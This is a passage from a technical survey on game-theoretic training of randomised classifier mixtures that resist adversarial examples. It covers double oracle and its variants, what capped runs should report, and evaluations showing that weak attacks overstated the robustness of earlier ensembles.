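| 5 | −0.467 | −0.484 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

With a cap of five rounds, the learner should return its round 4 mixture, which has a worst-case loss of −0.480, rather than its round 5 mixture, which has a worst-case loss of −0.467. A sixth round would not change this, since its mixture has a worst-case loss of −0.478. Almost all of the 0.070 gap at round 4 came from the attacker's poor mixture, so the learner's mixture was much better than the gap suggested.

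Choosing the mixture with the lowest L⁺ is risky when L⁺ is estimated by a gradient attack, because the estimate may be low only because the attack did badly on that mixture. Suppose mixture A has a true worst-case error of 0.32 and the attack found 0.31, while mixture B has a true error of 0.36 and the attack found only 0.28. The program would return B, although A has the lower true error. Before choosing, the program should attack all saved mixtures again, with the same number of steps and restarts for each. It can first score each mixture on every attack from the run, which takes little time because the payoff table already holds most of the losses. For images, it can pick the most damaging known alteration of each image separately.

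The attacker's saved mixtures need the same treatment, with an equal training budget for each, because failed training makes the estimate of L⁻ too high. Once a classifier mixture has been chosen, its loss should be estimated again with a fresh attack, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low.

Frost and colleagues call the result of a run an "empirical equilibrium" when one oracle is a trained network with no known error bound. The term also fits most classifier runs. They identify one case in which the trained oracle's error doesn't matter. If the defending team loses no flags against an exact attacker, and the payoff estimates are accurate, no defence can do better. Likewise, a mixture of classifiers with a verified worst-case loss of zero is optimal, even if the training was poor.

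### Better starting lists

Better starting lists can improve the result reached in a fixed number of rounds. In *CAP-DO* (July 2026), Wang and colleagues learn such lists from earlier games. In their main test, a defender inspects three of 30 targets and an attacker attacks three, so each player has 4,060 pure strategies. The strategies stay the same from game to game, but the targets' values, the costs and the effectiveness of inspections change.

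The method first solves 100 games and marks each strategy that entered a list as a best response or had positive probability in the final mixture. It then trains one model per player to rank strategies by how likely they are to be useful in a given game. For a new game, ordinary double oracle starts with lists of each player's 50 highest-ranked strategies. The program certifies a result only if the gap is at most 0.05 on a normalised scale. If the rounds run out first, it calls another solver or marks the result as uncertified.

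When the program could extend the lists three times, it certified 88 percent of 150 test cases, compared with 0.7 percent from a cold start. The cold start began with smaller lists, so the fairer comparison is with a hand-written rule that also chose 50 strategies per player, which certified 74 percent. With ten extensions, CAP-DO certified all 150. On a larger game with 9,880 strategies per player, preparing the solved games took almost five minutes, and ranking the strategies added 0.12 seconds per new game. The preparation is worthwhile only for someone who solves many related games, such as an operator who retrains a spam filter every week.

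Wang and colleagues also prove that if no loss changes by more than δ from one game to the next, the gap of a fixed pair of mixtures changes by at most 2δ. If last week's pair had a gap of 0.02 and no loss has changed by more than 0.01, its gap is now at most 0.04.

A further test, with 16 targets, shows why the program must check both players. In this test, it accepted the mixtures from the learned lists whenever the attacker could not gain much by deviating, without checking whether the defender could do better. With the simpler of two ranking models, the false-acceptance rate was 36.2 percent, and the accepted cases had an undetected gap of 0.526 on the defender's side, more than ten times the tolerance. With the better model, the figures were 8.6 percent and 0.103. A verifier for neural networks also leaves the defender's side unchecked.

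CAP-DO's certificates are sound because its oracles were exact, testing every strategy in finite lists. With trained classifiers and gradient attacks, learned starting lists could still save rounds, but a small measured gap would not certify the result.

### Variants suited to a limited number of rounds

Several other methods change the loop itself. Many build on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a form of double oracle that trains its responses by reinforcement learning. Most of the tests below therefore use the card games Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are small versions of poker, and Goofspiel, a bidding game.

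McAleer and colleagues propose anytime double oracle, in which a later mixture is never worse than an earlier one. It replaces the restricted game with two games, one for each player. In the learner's game, the learner may use only its listed classifiers, but the attacker may use any attack. The solution is the mixture of listed classifiers with the lowest worst-case loss in the full game, and this loss cannot rise as the list grows. In round 2 of the three-strategy game, the learner would use classifier 1 two-thirds of the time and classifier 2 one-third of the time. Its worst-case loss would be 2/3, compared with 1 from keeping the best mixture so far.

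With exact oracles, the method reaches an equilibrium in no more rounds than there are pure strategies. If several best responses tie, it must add one not yet on the list, or it can get stuck. For large games, it alternates between finding a best response and reweighting the list, much like the algorithm described earlier for a fixed list of classifiers. If this leaves an error of at most ε in each game, the players' total possible gain from deviating can rise by at most 2ε from one round to the next.

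On random games with 500 strategies per player, anytime double oracle came much closer to equilibrium than the ordinary loop. But its reweighting takes many best-response searches, about 100 per round in the Leduc poker experiments. A faster version keeps training a single response while the weights change, but it has no guarantee.

A designer can get much of the benefit by running the ordinary loop and reweighting the classifiers once, at the cap. With an exact attack and enough steps, the result is at least as good as any saved mixture, because every saved mixture uses only classifiers from the final list.

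Online double oracle has no restricted game to solve. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, instead let each player adjust its probabilities a little at every step, giving more weight to strategies that have done well. Each player also looks for a best response to the opponent's average play since its own list last changed. If the response is new, the player adds it and resets its probabilities to equal values. After T steps, the players' average mixtures form an equilibrium to within

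√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T),

where k₁ and k₂ are the final list sizes and losses lie between 0 and 1. With 50 strategies on each list and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.2. A version that adds strategies less often has a bound of about 0.34 in the same example. Nobody can use the formula to choose a cap in advance, because the lists may grow to include every strategy.

Online double oracle converged faster than ordinary double oracle in almost all of 15 test games. However, the researchers counted every step of the slow iterative solver they used for the restricted games, and a linear program would have avoided those steps. The poker results are more relevant to classifiers because progress is measured in best-response searches, and in poker too the online method came closer to equilibrium than the other double oracle methods.

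The reset to equal probabilities discards what the player has learned. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, published in November, give a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. For a classifier c that arrives after τ steps, this weight is

e^(−ητL(c, q̄)),

where q̄ is the attacker's average mixture so far and η is the learning rate. It takes only one evaluation, because the expected loss against the average equals the average of the past losses. If two listed classifiers have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the learner uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Online double oracle would use each a third of the time.

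Virtual Double Oracle's bound shrinks in proportion to √(k/T), without the logarithm, where k is the size of the larger list. The bound holds only if new strategies do not receive too much of the probability when they join the lists. It covers only deviations to strategies already on the lists, so finding the rest of the gap still requires a full search for best responses.

On Kuhn poker, the lists contained an equilibrium after about 20 searches, while online double oracle needed about 55. With approximate oracles, however, the basic version did worse than online double oracle on Leduc poker and on a four-card version of Goofspiel, probably because it relies too heavily on early, noisy responses. A version that gives past results less weight did best, but the researchers chose how much to reduce the weight after seeing how each setting performed. Classifier oracles are approximate, so the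 basic version is a poor choice for them.

Global PSRO chooses new strategies by how much they improve the whole list. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (May 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues motivate this approach by proving a limit on rules that use only the restricted game's payoffs to pick the mixture to respond to. For any such rule and any N, there is a game with N strategies per player in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. This limit applies to double oracle, which picks the mixture by solving the restricted game exactly. A rule that used payoffs from the full game could solve some of these games in a few rounds.

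The method first trains responses to several mixtures, one from the ordinary rule and the others random. For each candidate response, it then estimates how exploitable the best mixture on the enlarged list would be, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the opposing response that it trained for this estimate. With exact oracles, the method still reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds. The table gives the estimated exploitability of the best mixture on each method's list in 13-card Goofspiel, after equal amounts of simulated play.

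| Simulated steps | Standard PSRO | Anytime PSRO | Global PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2 million | 0.579 | 0.404 | 0.305 |
| 38.4 million | 0.411 | 0.223 | 0.160 |
| 76.8 million | 0.284 | 0.223 | 0.056 |
| 153.6 million | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.046 |

The anytime version's lead over the standard one disappears by the end, so its list is most useful under a tight cap. But the table understates its advantage, because it is based on the best mixture the list allows rather than the one the method would return. On Kuhn poker, the standard method was slightly better than Global PSRO. For classifiers, Global PSRO would train several networks per round and attack each enlarged list, so it suits designers who can do more computation in each round to need fewer rounds.

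In the fixed-memory method from *Incremental Multiple Oracle* (Martin and Sandholm, AAMAS 2026), each player keeps a fixed number of strategies and changes the strategies themselves. Each iteration adjusts the strategies' probabilities to reduce what the players could gain within the small game, then improves the strategies that are currently best responses. A learner with room for ten networks could train those ten throughout the run instead of repeatedly adding and deleting them.

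Martin and Sandholm state no convergence theorem. On seven continuous games with few variables, their method reached low exploitability when each player had enough strategies, but they estimated exploitability on a fine grid, which would be impossible for images. Because the strategies keep changing, the program has to recompute their entries in the payoff table and save copies of the networks to return the best earlier mixture.

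### What a capped run should report

The report on a capped run should include:

- the cap, whether the designer fixed it in advance, and the numbers of rounds, training runs and attacks, with the total computing time
- the starting lists, any strategies that the program deleted, and the cost of any earlier runs that supplied the lists
- the round that produced the returned mixture, how many other mixtures were candidates, and how the program chose between them
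- the highest loss that a fresh attack found against this mixture, with the attack's settings, and the verified upper bound if there is one
- the lowest loss that training reached against the attacker's best mixture, with the round it came from and the training budget
- the measured gap, any known limits on the oracles' errors, and any negative gaps during the run
- L⁺, L⁻ and v for every round, so that readers can see whether the bounds were still improving
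- whether the result has a certificate for both players, for the attacker's side only, or for neither.

A report on many runs should include the capped ones in every average and give the share that reached the cap. It should also give a high percentile of the gap, such as the 95th, because a few runs can have very large gaps even when the average is small.

A suitable claim might read: "The run reached its cap of 200 rounds without converging. We returned the mixture from round 164, which had an error of 0.31 under a fresh attack and a verified worst-case error of at most 0.36. The measured gap was 0.04. We have no upper bound on the training error, so a much better mixture may exist."

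## Testing the finished mixture and comparing it with other methods

A mixture can do badly in use for three reasons, each with a different remedy. Suppose a mixture of decision trees fails on 60 percent of real attacks:

- **The game is unsolved.** The mixture errs on 36 percent of the modelled attacks, while the best mixture of the same kind of trees would err on 33 percent. More rounds or stronger oracles could recover these 3 points.
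- **The classifiers are too weak.** The best mixture of neural networks would err on 25 percent. Running the loop for longer with trees cannot recover these 8 points.
- **The game misdescribes the attacker.** The real attacker also rotates images, which the permitted set excludes. This accounts for the other 24 points, and only a different game can recover them.

The gap measures only how far the game is from being solved. The designer can check whether the classifiers are too weak by solving the game again with a larger model class, but checking whether the game misdescribes the attacker requires attacking the mixture in ways the game does not allow.

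### Running the test

The designer should split the data into three parts before the run. The oracles use the training set, the designer uses the validation set to choose settings and pick the final mixture, and the test set stays unused until the end. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* instead kept the version of each mixture that did best on attacked test images, and then the better of two runs. Such choices make the final scores slightly too high.

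The test should calculate the expected error exactly. For each altered image, the program runs every classifier in the mixture and adds up the probabilities of those that are wrong. Drawing one classifier at random would give the same result on average but with more noise.

Tests of the finished mixture should use different attacks from those used in training, because a classifier can learn to resist one attack without resisting others. Xie and colleagues found this when they tested the pair of networks from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that maximised cross-entropy, the loss used in training, the pair was more accurate than a single adversarially trained network (53.3 percent against 49.7 percent). Under an attack that maximised a loss based on differences between the classes' raw scores, the pair was less accurate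 (45.2 percent against 48.1 percent).

A reasonable set of tests includes gradient attacks with at least two losses, an attack on each classifier alone, and an attack designed for random mixtures, such as ARC. Each attack should use more steps and restarts than the attacks used in training, and the tester should keep increasing both until accuracy stops falling. Increasing the permitted distance also helps. If accuracy is still well above zero when the attacker can turn any image into any other, the attack is failing.

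For each image, the tester should keep the most damaging result from all the attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the mixture completely on 30 percent of the images, with no overlap between the two sets. Scored separately, each attack leaves an accuracy of 70 percent, but an attacker who picks the better one for each image lowers it to 40 percent.

The tester should score attacks from outside the permitted set separately, because the mixture was not built to resist them. These might be rotations or changes measured by another norm for images, or messages collected after training ended for a spam filter. If the attacker can retry, the tester should also report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

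### How weak attacks made mixtures look strong

The main criticism of randomised ensembles is that much of their measured robustness came from weak attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag argued this in 2022 using the pairs of networks described earlier, in which the second network trains on attacks against the first. They tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and norm. In all 16, the pair was more accurate than a single adversarially trained network under the averaged gradient attack, but less accurate under ARC. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the single network scored 24.3 percent under the maximum norm, while the pair scored 35.9 percent under the averaged attack and 19.5 percent under ARC.

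The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pairs, because the single networks faced only the standard gradient attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper used ARC on both single networks and pairs. In it, a single ResNet-20, a small image network, scored 42.0 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.7 percent for the same architecture in 2022. However, the criticism does not depend on this difference, because the pair did best under ARC by always using its first network.

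Simple arithmetic could have exposed the problem. The second network had no robustness of its own, so an attacker could fool it on every image, and the mixture used it about 10 percent of the time. The standard attack fooled the first ResNet-20 on 54.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. On those images, attacking the first network alone gives an error of at least 0.9. On the others, attacking the second network gives at least 0.1. The mixture's error is therefore at least

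0.9 × 0.543 + 0.1 × 0.457 ≈ 0.535,

so its accuracy could be at most 46.5 percent. The averaged attack had given 61.1 percent. Anyone testing a mixture can do this check with attacks on the individual classifiers.

### When two classifiers beat one

The 2023 paper is partly a reply to the 2022 criticism, since it works out when a random mixture does help. For two classifiers with worst-case errors e₁ and e₂, let d be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both with the same alteration. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that mixing helps exactly when

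d > |e₁ − e₂|.

The best mixture then gives the two classifiers equal weight and has an error of (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2. Otherwise, no mixture does better than the more robust classifier alone.

For example, if the errors are 0.50 and 0.55 and d is 0.10, an even mixture has an error of 0.475. If d is only 0.04, the learner should always use the first classifier. The theorem also shows that no pair of classifiers has a unique optimum at 90 and 10 percent, which casts doubt on any experiment that finds one, as the tests of the earlier pairs did.

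For three classifiers, one of ten mixtures is always optimal: a single classifier, an even mixture of two or of all three, or a mixture with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in some order. Finding the best mixture of more than three classifiers requires an iterative search like the reweighting algorithm described earlier.

The paper also gives a limit for any number of classifiers. If their worst-case errors in increasing order are e₁, e₂, …, e_M, no mixture of them can have an error below the smallest of

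e₁, e₂/2, e₃/3, …, e_M/M.

A mixture trained by double oracle may do no better than a single classifier. The learner trains each new classifier against a fixed set of attacks, so a fresh attack may fool it almost every time. Suppose the first classifier has an error of 0.3 under fresh attacks and all the others have an error of 1. The attacker can then always fool at least one classifier in the mixture, so an equally weighted mixture has an error of at least 1/2 with two classifiers and 1/3 with three, both above 0.3. A mixture of four could beat the first classifier alone, but only if the attacker could rarely fool several at once.

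An alteration that fools one network in a mixture tends to fool the others, which limits how much mixing reduces the error. Four networks that each err on 51 percent of attacked images could in theory form a mixture with an error of 13 percent, but the best mixture of four that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained had an error of 48 percent.

### What trained mixtures gain under stronger tests

Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, adds networks one at a time. The first is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later one starts from the previous network's weights and trains on fresh attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. During this training, the program periodically recalculates the mixture's probabilities. Because the attacks also target the new network, it must become somewhat robust itself. The method resembles the learner's half of double oracle, but it keeps no list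 of attacks and so provides no lower bound on the value of the game.

The researchers compared the finished mixture with mixtures made in two simpler ways: training the networks independently from different random weights, and taking networks from MRBoost, a method for building deterministic ensembles. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the ARC attack with a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel. The ResNet-20 mixtures had five networks and the ResNet-18 mixtures had four.

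| Training method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0% | 48.7% |
| Independently trained networks | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| MRBoost networks, used at random | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| BARRE | 47.4% | 52.1% |

The mixtures kept a gain of 3 to 5 points under an attack designed for them, so the 2022 criticism does not apply to every random mixture. But most of the gain came from having several robust networks. For ResNet-18, training the networks independently gave 2.7 of the 3.4 points. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

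Running all four MRBoost networks on every image and combining their outputs gave 52.15 percent, almost the same as BARRE's 52.13 percent. The random mixture needs a quarter of the computation per image but the same amount of memory. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a larger single network can match the deterministic ensemble in robustness and computation.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* had reported a smaller gain two years earlier. Its method trains a fixed number of networks together. Most steps update one randomly chosen network on attacks against the current mixture, but at regular intervals a step updates the mixture's probabilities instead. The mixtures contained up to four ResNet-18 networks and were trained for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 per network. The final test used AutoPGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size, with two losses, 100 steps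 and five restarts. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by more than 1 point without losing accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long for two networks, eight times for three and 12 times for four.

That gain disappeared when Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023. They largely followed the original set-up and again attacked with AutoPGD, using both losses. They also tested their own method, FRAT, which updates every network at every step.

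| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| The pair from *Randomization matters* | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| The 2021 method, four networks | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT, two networks | 48.5% | 23.9% |
| FRAT, four networks | 49.4% | 25.5% |

The 2021 method kept a 1-point advantage on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. FRAT did better on both datasets, but its test did not include an attack like ARC, so its true advantage may be smaller.

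### Scores for double oracle and for a game between existing defences

Aung and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of double oracle itself on image classifiers, using a learner that searches for a new architecture in each round. On CIFAR-10, their method was 62.31 percent accurate under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. AdvRush, the architecture search their method builds on, was the best competitor at 60.87 percent, and an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 49.8 percent. The fairest estimate of double oracle's contribution is therefore about 1.4 points, since AdvRush alone already has most of the lead over ResNet-18.

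Under projected gradient attacks, the double oracle method scored 59.57 percent with 20 steps and 57.20 percent with 100. The drop of more than 2 points suggests that stronger attacks would lower the score further. The main text includes no results for ARC or AutoAttack and no explanation of how the gradient attack handled a mixture. Until someone runs those tests, the evidence that double oracle makes deep networks more robust is weak. Those tests should also include the best single network in the final mixture, to show whether mixing helped.

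A game built from existing defences gives a much larger gain. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) listed several defences, including adversarially trained networks and classifiers that transform their inputs at random. They also listed attacks on single defences and on combinations of them. They measured each defence's accuracy under each attack and solved the resulting game with a linear program. Double oracle solves a restricted game of the same kind, but this method has no oracles to add new defences or attacks.

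The mixture's accuracy was 63 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 percent for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 24.5 percent, compared with 11 percent. The mixture probably did better because the defences have different weaknesses. An attack designed for one defence fooled the others only about 22 percent of the time on average.

These scores are upper limits on the true accuracy, because the researchers took the lowest accuracy under any single attack in their study. A new attack, or an attacker who chose the best listed attack for each image, could lower the scores. In a test on undefended networks, the researchers also let the defender reject inputs on which its classifiers disagreed. A version of their attack tailored to that rule succeeded 50 percent more often on CIFAR-10 than the general version. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Dbouk and Shanbhag included this mixture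 in their 2023 comparisons. An obvious next step would be to add an attacker's oracle, so that each new mixture faces a new attack.

The usual benchmark for single classifiers is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2024 the best networks had passed 70 percent on CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel. They were far larger than ResNet-18 and trained on millions of generated images, so comparing them with small mixtures is a poor way to measure the value of mixing. The leaderboard requires classifiers to give the same output every time, which excludes random mixtures. A double oracle mixture could enter only as a deterministic vote, and Aung and colleagues' published scores do not include the AutoAttack result that an entry needs.

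### Why plain alternation can cycle

In the simplest alternative to double oracle, the players take turns, each responding only to the other's latest strategy. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* proves that this can go on forever, even with linear classifiers and exact best responses.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for the positive class and −0.1 for the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts positive examples down by 0.2 and negative ones up by 0.2. The averages become −0.1 and 0.1, so the learner's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then shifts both classes the other way, the averages become 0.3 and −0.3, and the learner goes back to a positive weight.

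In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each class by 0.1, which brings both averages to zero, so the learner ignores the feature. Alternation never reaches this solution because the attacker always moves as far as it can. Double oracle keeps both extreme shifts on its list and can mix them. For example, shifting positive examples down by 0.2 three-quarters of the time and up by 0.2 the rest of the time also brings their average to zero.

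The paper proves that alternation fails to converge when there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. In an experiment with 10,000 artificial training examples, the alternating classifier got every unaltered test example right but had zero robust accuracy.

The theorem assumes that each player responds fully before the other moves. Practical adversarial training usually computes a fresh attack for each batch and then changes the network only slightly, which makes such reversals less likely. The paper also shows that, for linear classifiers, it is safer to put the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimise that loss directly. This finds a classifier that ignores the vulnerable features. The equilibrium in this game is a single classifier, so alternation fails here even though the learner doesn't need to randomise.

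### Fictitious play and other ways to mix

In each round of fictitious play, both players add a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, not just the latest move. The method needs the same two oracles as double oracle but no linear program.

Adam and colleagues compared double oracle with fictitious play on two games in which each player picks one number. Double oracle converged quickly in both, and fictitious play was much slower. In the second game, double oracle's mixture for one player settled on four points, while fictitious play seemed to approach a continuous distribution with peaks at those points. With classifiers, approximating such a distribution would mean storing many similar networks.

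In the game worked by hand earlier, double oracle closed the gap faster than fictitious play. Starting from the same point, double oracle had a gap of 0.018 after five rounds, while fictitious play still had a gap of about 0.79 after ten. Fictitious play can change its mixture only by adding one more strategy to the average, so poor early choices keep much of their weight. The linear program in double oracle can drop them at once. Fictitious play saves almost no time per round by skipping this program, because a small linear program takes far less time to solve than a classifier takes to train.

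Multiplicative weights suits a different problem, in which the learner already has K classifiers and only needs to choose their probabilities. It works like the reweighting algorithm described earlier, but multiplies each classifier's weight by a factor that shrinks as that classifier's loss grows. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the attacks are exact, the average mixture after T steps is within √(ln K / 2T) of the best mixture of those classifiers. This guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 115 steps for ten classifiers and 230 for a hundred, compared with 4,000 and 40,000 steps under the earlier algorithm's bound.

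Reweighting cannot make up for a poor list of classifiers. In a test by Xie and colleagues on artificial data with two features, methods that only reweighted 20 randomly generated linear classifiers varied widely between runs and did much worse than methods that also trained the classifiers.

At each step, FRAT updates every network with a gradient step on attacked inputs, then reweights the networks multiplicatively. Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. The proof concerns distributions over all possible networks, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a program with two to four networks. It also assumes that the attacker responds to the average of all past mixtures, but in the experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the attacker responded only to the latest one.

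| Method | Guarantee | Work per round | Size of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | An epsilon-equilibrium, if the oracles are exact and the loss is continuous | Train one classifier, attack the mixture, solve a linear program | From one classifier to hundreds |
| Fictitious play | Converges in finite zero-sum games; little known for continuous ones | Train one classifier, attack the average of all earlier ones | Up to one classifier per round |
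| Multiplicative weights | Close to the best mixture of the K listed classifiers, if the attacks are exact | Attack the mixture, measure K losses | Up to K classifiers |
| Gradient descent on M networks | None for a small M | One attack on a batch, up to M gradient steps | M networks |
| Ordinary adversarial training | None for deep networks | One attack on a batch, one gradient step | One network |

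A round takes much longer in some methods than in others. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one step took 0.72 seconds for ordinary adversarial training and 3.19 seconds for FRAT with four networks. A round of double oracle may include a complete training run.

### Problem sizes for which the method pays

Double oracle is most useful when its oracles can be exact or nearly so. This is possible for classifiers with up to about three numerical features, and for larger problems whose structure allows an exact search. Šilhavý's decision trees reached the exact value on several small problems. When the oracles are this accurate, the designer gets a near-optimal mixture and a believable measure of how much better any other mixture could be. None of the alternatives in the table provides both as quickly.

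The double oracle method can also be useful when an organisation already has a few dozen classifiers with different weaknesses. The program can then check every classifier against the current attacks, so it doesn't need the learner's oracle. Each round involves solving a small linear program and finding a new attack on the mixture, with no training. Rathbun and colleagues' results suggest that the gain can be large when attacks on one classifier rarely fool the others, but testing this still requires a good enough attacker's oracle.

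For deep networks on images, the method has not yet justified the computing time it needs. Fifty rounds require training 50 networks and attacking increasingly large mixtures, with no guarantee about the result. A designer with that much computing time should first train a larger single network. If each image has to pass through a small network, it is better to start by training about four robust networks independently and optimising their probabilities. Double oracle is then worth trying only if it beats both alternatives under the same attacks and with the same total computing time.
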